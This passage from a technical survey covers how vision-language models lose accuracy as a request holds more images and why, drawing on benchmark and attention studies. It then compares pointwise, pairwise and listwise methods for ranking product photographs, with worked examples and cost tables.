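| 20 | 68.6% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 62.8% | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| 100 | 57.4% | 55.7% | 55.3% |

Because random guessing scores 50%, the loss is larger than it looks. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and flips a coin on the rest. If its accuracy is a, the share it answers without guessing is 2a − 1. On that assumption, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 77% of the questions without guessing when given one image, 44% with ten and 15% with 100.

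Accuracy also starts to fall as soon as a request holds a second image. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6.4 points when a single irrelevant image joined the relevant one, and another 3 to 5 points each time the set doubled from five to ten, from ten to 20 and from 50 to 100. Cutting a request from 100 images to 50 should therefore improve accuracy only modestly, while cutting it to two or three helps a great deal.

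Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the loss comes from irrelevant images. They had Qwen3-VL-8B process 50 images, then hid all but the relevant one while it answered. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 80.7%, recovering about three quarters of the 29 points lost in going from one image to 50. The rest of the loss remained because the model had already mixed information from earlier images into its representation of the relevant one.

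Nobody knows in advance which image is relevant, so Xiao and colleagues trained one additional vector, ReToken, to pick out the image that best fits the question. The model then answered from that image only, which raised accuracy with 50 images to 72.0%. This confirms that a large part of the loss is a failure to find the right image, since the model can often answer once the image has been found for it. The method works inside an open model and isn't available to people who use a commercial API.

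### Problems that need several images at once

Visual Haystacks has one useful image and many useless ones. Selecting images doesn't help when every image contains part of the answer, as in a physics problem with a diagram of the apparatus and two graphs of the results. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 such problems from olympiads in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with about three images each. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 50.5% of them, compared with 75.7% on OlympiadBench, an earlier set of mostly single-image competition problems. The problems in the two sets differ, so we can't attribute the 25-point gap to the number of images alone.

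The researchers' breakdown by image count needs caution for the same reason. Accuracy was about 40% on problems with one image and below 15% on those with six or more, but competition problems with six figures may simply be harder. A better-controlled experiment kept the problems the same and joined all the images in each problem into a single composite. Models consistently did better with the composite, although it contained the same information. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate images is itself a source of error. Composites are riskier for screenshots and documents, because an API may shrink a large image until small text becomes unreadable.

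In an analysis of the wrong answers, 41% came from faulty logic, 29% from failing to connect the images correctly and 13% from misreading images. Accuracy rose almost steadily as the researchers raised the limit on reasoning from 512 to 16,384 tokens, and the version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length beat the standard version by about 10 points. By contrast, the small models that Tian and colleagues studied lost visual accuracy late in their reasoning. The results may differ because the problems here depend much more on logic.

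Chen and colleagues also gave 52 of the problems to people. Experts solved more than 80%, trained non-experts more than 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro 48% (25 of 52). The model clearly did worse than the experts, but chance could explain its gap to the non-experts, because its score on so few problems has a sampling error of about 7 points.

Errors also accumulate when a user asks a series of questions. *VisChainBench* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,457 tasks with up to 27 images and six turns of conversation, such as diagnosing a broken device, choosing a tool and checking the repair. In the part with written questions, GPT-4o answered 77.7% of the questions correctly but completed only 31.6% of the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller Google model, answered 82.0% of the questions correctly and completed 46.1% of the tasks.

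Most of the difference between the two measures comes from multiplying the per-question accuracy across several questions. At 77.7% per question, a model gets three questions in a row right 47% of the time and four in a row 36% of the time. Neither measure isolates the effect of the number of images, but the second is closer to what a user would experience, because a single wrong step makes the whole repair fail.

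### Progress, and what is known about newer models

*MUIRBENCH* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,600 multiple-choice questions with two to nine images each, on 12 tasks that include spotting differences and understanding maps. People answered 93.2% correctly and GPT-4o 68.0%, while random guessing would score 24%. GPT-4o did well at matching images with text (86.9%) but was no better than chance at putting images in order (23.4%, against 87.5% for people).

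For every question, Wang and colleagues also made a nearly identical one with no correct answer, for example by replacing one of the images. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26.8 points lower on these unanswerable questions. The invented cow in MIOH suggests that GPT-5 still had some of the same trouble a year later.

MMIU (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 11,698 questions on 52 tasks and between two and 32 images per question. GPT-4o scored highest of about two dozen models, at 55.7%. Models were better at questions about what images show than at questions about the order of events or the arrangement of objects in space. Some models without any multi-image training outperformed many that had it, which the researchers take as evidence that skill with single images is the foundation for skill with multiple images.

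If they are right, the rapid progress on single charts during 2026 should carry over at least partly to requests with many images. However, many-image accuracy can also improve without single-image accuracy improving, so a developer can't work out one from the other. On Visual Haystacks, InternVL2 and the newer InternVL3.5-8B scored almost the same with one image (88.1% and 87.5%), but with 20 images InternVL2 scored 55.2% and InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0%.

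No results on any of these tests have turned up for models released in the second half of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest commercial model with a score on any of them is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Even LIVE, which appeared in November 2026, includes only one commercial model, GPT-4o. GPT-5's successors probably lose less accuracy than GPT-5, which fell from 91% to 55%, but these tests don't show whether they now lose 5 points or 25 with eight images.

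Most of these tests also use everyday photographs, diagrams or exam problems, so their results are a poor guide to accuracy on medical scans, where a single CT examination can contain hundreds of images.

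## Why do models lose track across images?

There are at least four possible reasons why a model might correctly describe a red car but place it in the wrong photograph. The request may contain too many visual tokens. The model may share too little information between the images to combine them. It may share information indiscriminately, so that a feature of one image ends up in another. Or it may have had little training on questions that require comparison.

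Experiments on open models give good evidence that excess tokens and misplaced features both contribute to the problem, and that better training recovers much of the lost performance. Too little exchange of information between images is only part of the explanation. Several models improved when researchers reduced the exchange, apparently because much of it was noise.

### Changing one thing at a time

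*More Images, More Problems?* (Das, Bulat and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIMIC, a test designed to separate these causes. It uses COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have labelled and outlined common objects. Software can use the labels to assemble a set of images with exactly four zebras, either all in one photograph or spread over several. It can also add photographs without zebras (distractors) or ask about giraffes as well. It can change each of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

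MIMIC has 13,800 questions, each covering 2 to 35 images. The model has to count objects, list all objects of a certain type (such as vehicles), name the object that appears in every image, or name the odd one out. It writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. The main experiments used three families of open models from 2024: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

When all the objects were in one image, LLaVA-OneVision's counting accuracy fell from 79.0% with one distractor to 66.5% with 34. When the objects were split across two images, it fell from 75.0% to 12.5%. The distractors seem mainly to disrupt adding up the counts from different images, since accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases if they only made the model count objects that weren't there.

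Two images usually contain more objects than one, which also makes counting harder. Das and colleagues therefore ran a version with the same total number of objects each time, always in a set of seven images. When four objects were all in one image, the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision counted them correctly 60% of the time. When they were spread over two, three or four images, accuracy was 10% or less. This is what would happen if the model counted the objects in one image and ignored the rest. Accuracy also fell steeply when a question asked about several kinds of object at once.

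The newer Qwen3-VL-8B and a much larger LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion parameters, also did well when the objects were in one image and worse when they were spread across several.

### Too many visual tokens

Each image added to a request gives the model another picture to keep track of and several hundred more visual tokens. To separate the two effects, Das and colleagues took counting questions with ten images, three of them relevant, and shortened the sequence by pooling, which replaces each run of neighbouring visual tokens with its average. The number of images stayed the same, but accuracy rose substantially in all the models when the sequence was four to eight times shorter.

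Pooling also removes detail, which might have helped by hiding clutter. To test this, the researchers shrank the images and enlarged them again, removing detail but keeping the number of tokens the same. This didn't produce the gain, so they attribute the improvement to the shorter sequence.

LLaVA-OneVision uses 730 tokens per image, or 7,300 for ten. It did best when pooling shortened the sequence to about the length of one or two ordinary images. Das and colleagues conclude that these models still behave largely like single-image models, and that sequence length does more harm than the number of images.

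That conclusion may be too strong, because pooling also brings the images closer together in the sequence. Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so most models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that this makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. If a model numbers tokens consecutively and uses 730 per image, matching corners of the first and tenth images are 6,570 positions apart. Pooling by a factor of eight cuts this to about 820.

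Some models increase the position number by less for each visual token than for each word. Others give each visual token separate coordinates for time, height and width, as *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Das and colleagues didn't vary the numbering by itself, so part of the gain from pooling may come from shorter distances between tokens.

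Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, they joined the images of each question into one composite with about the same number of tokens. The larger model of each family gained about three points on average over the four tasks. On the odd-one-out task, the gains were between 9 and 16 points. Joining the images also helped with the olympiad problems in OMIBench.

### Blocking attention between images

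The researchers then measured how much attention in LLaVA-OneVision went from the visual tokens of one image to those of the others, using 50 sets of four images. In the early layers, much of the attention went to other images. From about the middle of the network, nearly all of it stayed within the same image. The pattern was the same with six images.

During fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), Das and colleagues prevented visual tokens in the second half of the layers from attending to other images. Text tokens could still attend to every image, so the model could still combine information across images in those layers. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on about 198,000 new questions of the four MIMIC types and LLaVA-OneVision's existing multi-image training data.

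The 7B model improved from 54.0 to 63.8 on MIMIC and from 41.7 to 51.3 on the broader MuirBench. Its average over six existing tests, including MuirBench, rose by only 2.9 points. Its counting accuracy came to depend much less on whether the objects were spread across images. With four objects spread across four images, accuracy rose from 9% to 45.8%, but with all four in one image it fell from 60% to 43%.

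These gains combine the effects of the new data and blocked attention, and no 7B run used the new data alone. The two effects can be partly separated in the smaller models.

| Model and test | Original | New data, no blocking | New data and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, MIMIC | 26.4 | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| 0.5B, MuirBench | 26.8 | 34.7 | 32.5 |
| 1.5B, MIMIC | 29.8 | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| 1.5B, MuirBench | 31.1 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
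| 7B, MIMIC | 54.0 | not run | 63.8 |
| 7B, MuirBench | 41.7 | not run | 51.3 |

In the 0.5B model, the new data produced nearly 20 of the 23 points gained on MIMIC. Blocking added the other three but lowered the MuirBench score by two. The 1.5B model scored higher on both tests without blocking, but blocking may not explain the difference, because the unblocked run also trained all the weights of the language model instead of adapters.

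So the experiment shows that the models can do without much of the exchange in later layers, but not that blocking attention caused most of the improvement. Blocking the later exchange also saves an estimated 81% of computation in the 0.5B model. The early exchange matters more. When the researchers blocked attention in the first half of the layers instead, the 0.5B model's MIMIC score fell below 39, compared with 46.1 with no blocking.

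### Features that leak from one image to another

Blocking the exchange of information between images might help because that exchange carries errors. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, using 500 pairs of images and asking the model to choose a caption for one image in each pair. The options were the correct caption (for example, "yellow tulips"), the other image's caption ("red roses") and a merged caption ("yellow tulips and red roses").

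With only the target image, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL clearly favoured the correct caption out of three. With both images, it barely distinguished between the captions. In one example, replacing the second picture, of blue irises, with one of sunflowers changed the model's wrong answer from tulips and irises to tulips and sunflowers. The researchers call this cross-image information leakage.

Stronger models also lose accuracy but make different mistakes. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 85.3% with one image to 76.7% with two, yet it chose the merged caption less often. The only other wrong option was the other image's caption, so it must have chosen that more often, mixing up the images rather than blending them.

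Giving the model one image at a time prevents leakage and worked for MIOH's questions about presence, but it does worse when a question spans several images. On MIRB, a test of reasoning over several images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.5% when it processed the images together and 38.2% when it answered for each image separately and then combined its answers.

Park and colleagues propose a compromise called FOCUS. The model processes the full set several times, each time with noise over all the images but one, and software combines the results. FOCUS raised the score of the 32B version of Qwen3-VL from 54.8% to 70.5% on a test of matching a caption to one of two similar pictures. On MuirBench, models with seven or eight billion parameters gained only 0.4 points on average.

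Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, studied how models keep images apart. Many models place special marker tokens before and after each image. Tokens in an image attend strongly to that image's own markers, so they all receive a similar added vector, which works like a tag for that image. Removing the markers or replacing them with other special tokens lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

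Tagging is incomplete, however, and some attention still goes to other images. The researchers strengthened the tagging by multiplying the markers' vectors by a constant greater than one, with no extra training. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention from the third image to the earlier two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed. The model's MuirBench score rose from 37.3% to 42.4%. Some other models gained much less. Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved by 0.7 points and InternVL3-8B by almost nothing.

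Reducing attention between images therefore helps some models, most clearly small ones. But a model can't match a point in one image with a point in another if no information passes between the images.

### Precise attention matters more than the amount

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied this kind of matching directly. The first image has a marked point, and the second has four labelled candidates, one of which matches it. The match can be an exact copy of a drawn shape, the same spot in another view of a scene, or the same part of a different object, such as the left ear of another cat.

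Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with different queries and keys. Zhang found that comparison runs mainly through 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang then kept these heads' total attention to the first image the same but spread it evenly over the image or shuffled it. Accuracy on the copies and the two-view scenes fell by 15 to 32 points, while the same changes to other sets of heads lowered it by at most 7 points. Because the total attention stayed the same, the loss must come from changing which parts of the image the heads attended to.

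In Qwen3-VL-8B, all 32 heads lie in the first two thirds of the network. This may help explain why Das and colleagues found that blocking exchange in early layers did serious harm, while blocking it in later layers did little.

Qwen3-VL-8B was weak at matching parts of different objects, scoring 43.0% when guessing would give 25%. When Zhang trained only the queries and keys of the 32 heads, accuracy rose to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, so the gain doesn't prove that these particular heads were the bottleneck. A more revealing result is that the correct candidate's total attention to the first image more than doubled, so here accuracy improved with more exchange between the images.

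The extra attention was also more selective. Before training, attention to the marked point was 1.3 times as strong from the correct candidate as from the wrong ones. After training, the ratio was 1.9. In a version with small adapters in every layer, it reached 3.0, and accuracy was 79.2%. Across all the trained versions, this ratio closely followed accuracy.

Zhang's results can be reconciled with those of Das and Lee if attention between images carries both useful matches and noise. Reducing this attention would then remove mostly noise from a model that attends indiscriminately, while increasing it would help a model that has learned what to match.

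Attention can also work well without improving the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the exact copy of a shape only 41% of the time. Zhang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors just before it answered, and the probe identified the right option 64% of the time. The model had made the comparison but didn't use the result when it answered.

### Which image does the question mean?

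Something similar happens when a model has to find one image among many. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested individual attention heads on Visual Haystacks, with ten images per question. In each of four open models, a single head attended most to the right image 79% to 84% of the time. The best of three dedicated embedding models picked the right image 75% of the time.

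In Qwen3-VL-8B, one attention head favoured the relevant image 83% of the time. If the model answered from the image this head favoured, as accurately as when it receives only the relevant image, and guessed whenever the head was wrong, it would be right about 81% of the time. In the ReToken study it scored only 69.2% with ten images, so it seems to have better information about which image is relevant than its answers reflect.

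Models may lose track partly because an attention head can attend to the right image without passing useful information about it to later layers. In one study, researchers ranked heads by how reliably they attended to the right image, and again by how well their output identified it. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Disabling heads that ranked highly in both had the most consistent effect on the model's answers.

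Models can also attend to the wrong image while they reason. In *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (Li, 2026), InternVL3.5-8B wrote about "Image 2" three times in one problem while attending mainly to Image 1, and wrongly concluded that Image 2 was a match. Li's remedy makes the model name the image it will examine next, then weakens its attention to the others. This raised accuracy by 3.7 points on BLINK and 1.1 on MuirBench. The project is still in progress, and these small gains leave most of the errors unexplained.

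### How much is a lack of training?

Training the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model on the new MIMIC-style questions instead of the existing multi-image data raised its MIMIC score from 26.4 to 56.2, but raised its average on three other multi-image tests only from 33.8 to 36.0. The model had mostly learned the four tasks. Training on a single task sometimes made another worse. After training only on finding the object common to all images, the model scored 3.7% on finding the odd one out, down from 8.3%.

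Training on a broader range of examples transfers better to new tasks. In *Mimic Human Cognition, Master Multi-Image Reasoning*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 114,000 examples that included single images, sets of images and video frames. The model learned to reason using five kinds of step, such as surveying all the images, focusing on the relevant one and noting what could be confused. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and a valid sequence of steps.

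The model's MuirBench score rose by 13.7 points, overtaking GPT-4o's, without any change to how attention works. The model also gained three points on MMMU-Pro, which mostly tests single-image questions, so some of the improvement probably comes from better general reasoning.

All the evidence about attention comes from open models, because outsiders can't inspect the attention inside Claude, GPT or Gemini. Das and colleagues say only that they expect their conclusions to hold for closed models. GPT-5's errors in MIOH look similar to those of open models, but they may have different causes.

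Developers can still run a version of the pooling experiment through an API. On Claude, a 500×500 copy of a 1000×1000 image uses a quarter of the tokens. Enlarging the copy back to 1000×1000 restores the token count but not the detail. If a model answers better with the small copies than with the enlarged ones, the length of the request is contributing to its errors.

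## How can a model be made to rank images?

A VLM can score images one at a time (pointwise ranking), compare them two at a time (pairwise ranking) or order a whole list at once (listwise ranking). The same model usually ranks images better by comparing pairs than by scoring each image alone, but comparing every pair takes many requests. Listwise ranking can be done in one request, and strong or specially trained models do it well, but small general-purpose models can return a worse order than the one they were given.

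Suppose an online shop has 20 photographs of a backpack, each 1000×1000 pixels, and wants the best five for its product page. The written criterion is "The whole backpack is visible, sharp and evenly lit". Claude uses 1,296 visual tokens for each photograph.

### Scoring one image at a time

The pointwise method takes 20 requests. Each contains one photograph, the criterion and a rubric that describes what each score means. For example, a 5 could mean that the whole backpack is in the frame and every seam is sharp, and a 3 that an edge is cut off or slightly blurred. Software then sorts the photographs by score. The requests can run at the same time, and the shop can score a 21st photograph later without repeating the others.

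Ties are unavoidable on a five-point scale when there are 20 photographs to score. If eight of them score 5, the shop still doesn't know which five of those to use. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but a model may not make them. In *Zero-shot Vision-Language Reranking for Cross-View Geolocalization* (2026), Erzurumlu, Anderson and colleagues asked models to match a street-level photograph to one of 20 aerial images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, gave almost every aerial image the same high score.

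The scale can also drift, since nothing ties a 4 in one request to a 4 in another. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B five times on the same pairs of edited images and measured how well its preferences agreed across runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.58 when the model scored each image separately and 0.71 when it compared the two directly. Small differences between scores therefore mean little. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a system for testing image generators, treats two aesthetic scores as tied if they differ by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

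Token probabilities can break some ties. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability pₖ to each possible score k, and software can compute the expected score:

ŝ = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

A model might write "4" for two photographs. For one, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 5%, 60% and 35%, so the probability-weighted average score is 4.30. For the other, they are 5%, 90% and 5%, so the average is 4.00. With a yes-or-no question, software can instead rank images by P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but a commercial API may not provide them.

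A more precise score doesn't help if the model judges the images poorly. In the aerial test, the search system that supplied the 20 candidates had put the right image first for 61.2% of queries. Reordering the candidates by expected score or by the probability of "yes" cut this to between 5% and 16%. The models were weak by current standards and the task was hard, but the result is a reason to compare any reranking with the original order.

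### Comparing two images at a time

A pairwise request shows the model two photographs and asks which better meets the criterion. Twenty photographs form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Models can favour an image because of its position in the request, so showing each pair in both orders is safer, which takes 380 requests. If the two answers agree, *DynT2I-Eval* uses that answer. If one is a tie, it uses the other, and if they contradict each other, it records a tie.

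VLMs rarely rate two images as equal, so contradictory answers may be a better sign of a tie than the model's own verdict. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a majority of people judged the two images to be about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while a majority of three VLMs did so in only five.

The simplest way to turn these results into a ranking is to count wins:

Wᵢ = number of images j for which P(i beats j) > 0.5

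The five photographs with the most wins go on the page. An alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each image i has a hidden strength sᵢ and that

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

Two images of equal strength each win half the time, and an image whose strength is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. An image that wins every comparison would get infinite strength, so the software usually adds a small penalty for extreme values.

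If every pair is compared equally often, counting wins and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths give the same order. At the best fit, each image's expected number of wins equals its actual number, so an image with more wins always has a higher strength. Bradley-Terry is useful when some pairs are missing because it accounts for the strength of each image's opponents. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" version that averages the model's probabilities over the two orders of each pair and uses them instead of wins and losses.

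### Ordering the whole list at once

In the listwise method, the shop sends all 20 photographs in one request, each with a label, and the model lists the labels from best to worst. This uses 25,920 visual tokens, the same as the pointwise method. The model can compare the photographs directly, but accuracy tends to fall as images are added. The model may also omit or repeat a label, so software should check that each appears exactly once.

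The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image of all, then the best of those left, and so on. If s₍ₖ₎ is the strength of the image in place k of a list of K images, the probability of the whole order is

P(order) = ∏ₖ e^(s₍ₖ₎) / (e^(s₍ₖ₎) + e^(s₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + e^(s₍K₎))

With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers use it to train ranking models and to combine several lists into one.

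A model can also rank images without writing out their order. Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), in *Very Efficient Listwise Multimodal Reranking for Long Documents*, trained a model called ZipRerank to order 20 page images labelled with letters. Software sorts the pages by the probability the model assigns to each letter as the first token of its answer. This took 0.36 seconds per list, compared with 2.19 seconds when the model wrote out the order, and it put the right page first equally often.

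### An example with four photographs

The methods can disagree even on a short list. Suppose the shop has only four photographs, A to D, and needs the best two.

In pointwise scoring, the model writes "4" for A, B and C and "3" for D. The expected scores are 4.30 for B, 4.00 for A, 3.80 for C and 3.10 for D.

To save requests, the shop then compares only three pairs, each in both orders. On average, the model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, B an 80% chance of beating C, and C an 80% chance of beating D. If the shop counts each probability as a fraction of a win, B has 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 wins, C has 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, A has 0.6 and D has 0.2. Photograph A comes third only because it was in one comparison, while B and C were in two.

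Bradley-Terry corrects for this. If D's strength s is set to zero, the values of e^s that fit all three results are 1 for D, 4 for C, 16 for B and 24 for A. For example, A's chance of beating B is 24 / (24 + 16) = 60%. Finally, the shop asks for a complete ranking in one request, and the model returns A, C, B, D.

| Method | Order | Best two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | B, A, C, D | A and B |
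| Win count, three pairs | B, C, A, D | B and C |
| Bradley-Terry, three pairs | A, B, C, D | A and B |
| One listwise request | A, C, B, D | A and C |

If the model's lists follow Plackett-Luce with these strengths, the most likely order is A, B, C, D, which has a probability of 24/45 × 16/21 × 4/5, or about 33%. The order A, C, B, D has a probability of about 10%, so the shop could easily get it by chance. But A and B take the top two places, in either order, about 70% of the time. A shop that only needs a set of good photographs can therefore be more confident in the result than one that needs the exact order. Repeating the request with the photographs shuffled and combining the lists can increase confidence further.

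### Ways to use fewer requests

The shop doesn't need to compare all 190 pairs to find five photographs. Sorting algorithms skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. Merge sort, which Erzurumlu and colleagues used, sorts small groups and then merges them. It needs at most 69 comparisons to put 20 images in order.

A knock-out tournament finds the best photograph in 19 matches. The second best must have lost to the winner, so the shop can find it by replaying only the winner's path through the draw, with the winner removed, which takes at most four matches. Repeating this for the third, fourth and fifth places brings the total to at most 35. Sorting and tournaments both assume consistent judgements, so one mistaken result can push a good photograph far down the list.

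With a sliding window, the model orders a few images per request, starting at the bottom of the list. For 20 images and a window of ten, it orders places 11 to 20, then 6 to 15, then 1 to 10. The best five in each window move up into the next, so three requests are enough to find the top five, though the order below fifth place is unreliable.

The model can also pick the best image from a small set. The shop splits the photographs into four groups of five, asks for the best in each, and then asks for the best of the four winners. That takes five requests. Each further place takes two more, one to pick a new winner from the group whose photograph was just chosen and one to compare the four winners again, so the top five take 13. For large collections, *JointRank* (2025) proposes having the model rank small blocks and using software to merge the partial rankings.

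The table gives the cost of each method for the 20 photographs at Claude Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens.

| Method | Requests | Images sent | Visual tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 20 | 20 | 25,920 | $0.10 |
| All pairs, one order | 190 | 380 | 492,480 | $1.97 |
| All pairs, both orders | 380 | 760 | 984,960 | $3.94 |
| Merge sort | at most 69 | 138 | 178,848 | $0.72 |
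| Tournament, top five | at most 35 | 70 | 90,720 | $0.36 |
| Best of a small set, top five | at most 13 | 56 | 72,576 | $0.29 |
| Sliding window of ten, top five | 3 | 30 | 38,880 | $0.16 |
| Listwise | 1 | 20 | 25,920 | $0.10 |

Showing each pair in both orders would double the figures for merge sort and the tournament. The criterion and any written reasoning add tokens to every request, so they add the most to methods that make many requests.

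### What direct comparisons of the methods show

VLMs generally judge image quality better by comparing images than by scoring each one alone. Li and colleagues tested how often a VLM agreed with people about which of two images was better. For edited images, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed 58.3% of the time when it scored each image alone and 83.7% when it compared them. For images generated from text, agreement rose from 49.1% to 60.5%. Another small open model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, reached 87.2% on the edited images by comparing them, while GPT-5 reached 75.5% by scoring them. However, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained specifically to judge images did slightly worse on the edited images when it compared them (73.3%) than when it scored them (75.0%).

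These tests only require choosing the better of two images, which suits the pairwise method. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues tested a ranking task in *Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026). The open model Qwen3.5-9B reordered ten surveillance images to find the one that matched a description, such as a man falling off a bicycle.

| Method | Right image first | Requests per search |
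|---|---|---|
| Original search order | 75.73% | 0 |
| Scoring each image | 80.13% | 10.00 |
| Comparing pairs | 84.88% | 9.09 |

The pairwise method needed so few requests because it compared the search system's first choice with each of the other nine images, then continued only among those that beat it. It averaged 9.09 requests, which means that two or more images rarely beat the first choice. It still sent about 18 images per search, compared with ten for scoring. The remaining images keep their original order, so the method is better suited to finding one image than to choosing five.

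Comparing images in pairs doesn't help enough when the model is too weak for the task. In the aerial test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B put the right image first for 25.0% of queries when it scored images from 0 to 100 and for 30.4% when it compared pairs. The original order had the right image first for 61.2%. LLaVA improved on the original order by only 3.6 points when it compared pairs.

Listwise ranking depends even more on the model. Sun and colleagues gave several models 1,658 questions about long documents, each with 20 candidate pages to rank. The right page came first in 45.5% of the original lists. GPT-5-mini raised this to 69.2% but took about 23 seconds per list, while Qwen3-VL-8B lowered it to 26.3%. ZipRerank, which Sun and colleagues built by training Qwen3-VL-8B to rank, reached 63.3%. The improvement suggests that Qwen3-VL-8B could already extract enough from the pages to rank them but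 had not learned how.

*When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking* (Cai, 2026) also found that training on lists helps. Cai trained a two-billion-parameter model in stages and tested it on expert queries about nature photographs, using nDCG@50, a score out of 100 that rewards placing relevant images higher in the top 50. Training on text rankings raised the score from 60.1 to 62.9. Training to judge one image at a time added only 0.3 points, and training to rank lists of images then added 5.8, bringing the score to 69.0. The last stage also used new examples, so the list format may not account for the whole gain. That stage added less than a point on document pages.

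Pointwise ranking, in which a model judges images one at a time, can still work better than ranking them as a list. Sun and colleagues report that LamRA, a ranking model that can do both, scored 56.1 on a set of document pages with pointwise ranking and 48.0 with listwise ranking.

The most direct comparison of ranking lists and comparing pairs with a recent commercial model is inconclusive. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs had GPT-5.6 Luna judge pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task, then trained the robot on those judgements. The model either compared pairs of pictures or ranked three, four or five at a time, using the same number of requests for each method.

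| Task | Trained on pairs | Trained on lists (best length) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89% | 86% |
| Close a door | 39% | 54% |
| Press a button | 38% | 41% |

The figures are the robot's average success rates over five runs, with standard errors as high as 20 points. Picking the best list length after seeing the results also favours the lists. Cutting the number of requests to a quarter, with one list of three pictures per training round, lowered success on the drawer to 49%. A list of three implies three pairwise results, but this experiment doesn't show that it can replace three separate comparisons.

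For the backpack photographs, a strong model could start with a listwise request, repeated a few times with the photographs shuffled. If the same photographs keep ranking around fifth, pairwise comparisons among those would settle the choice. Comparing the six closest candidates in both orders takes 30 requests and costs about 31 cents.

### Writing a criterion that can be judged from pixels

No ranking method can make up for a criterion that the photographs don't answer. A VLM can't see whether a backpack is comfortable or which photograph will sell more of them. If the shop asks anyway, it will get an order based on something else, probably general attractiveness. Each vague word therefore has to become something visible:

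| Vague criterion | Criterion a model can check |
|---|---|
| Looks professional | Plain background with no other objects |
| Shows the product well | The whole backpack is in the frame, with no strap cut off |
| Good quality | The stitching on the front pocket is sharp |
| Accurate colour | The fabric matches the colour in the attached reference photograph |

Even a clear criterion may have little effect on a model's accuracy. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 309 questions based on figures from computer vision papers. Each question showed two to four results and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as how well it preserved thin structures. The best VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the source paper's stated judgment 68.6% of the time, against 32.2% for guessing. When Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the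 six models they tested kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

This may be partly because a result that is best on one criterion is often best overall. A shop can check whether the model is applying its criterion by including a few attractive photographs that plainly fail it, such as a beautifully lit backpack with a strap cut off. If these still rank near the top, the model is ignoring the criterion.

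Strict requirements are better checked before ranking. The shop could first ask about each photograph, "Is any part of the backpack outside the frame?", remove those that fail, and rank the rest on a single quality such as sharpness. Defects are also better checked with their own question, because *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators, found that a VLM's ratings were too lenient on flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. If several qualities matter, the criterion should specify which one takes priority when they conflict.

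The criterion should focus on what differs between the images. All 20 photographs in the shop's collection show the backpack, so the criterion should name something that only some of them show, such as the open laptop compartment. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Saliency to Discriminability*, give the example of a search for "a dog catching a red frisbee". If most of the candidates show a dog, only the frisbee and the catch help to order them. Their method keeps the visual tokens that are relevant to the query and differ between candidates. With only 20% of the tokens, a model ranked two collections of photographs about as well as with all the tokens.

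When a criterion refers to something outside the image, the request needs to include it. In one VisionQ example, two of six models chose the right result when they had only the question and the candidates. All six did when they also had the full wording of the question and the original input image. This is a single example, but a model can't judge whether a colour is accurate without knowing the true colour.

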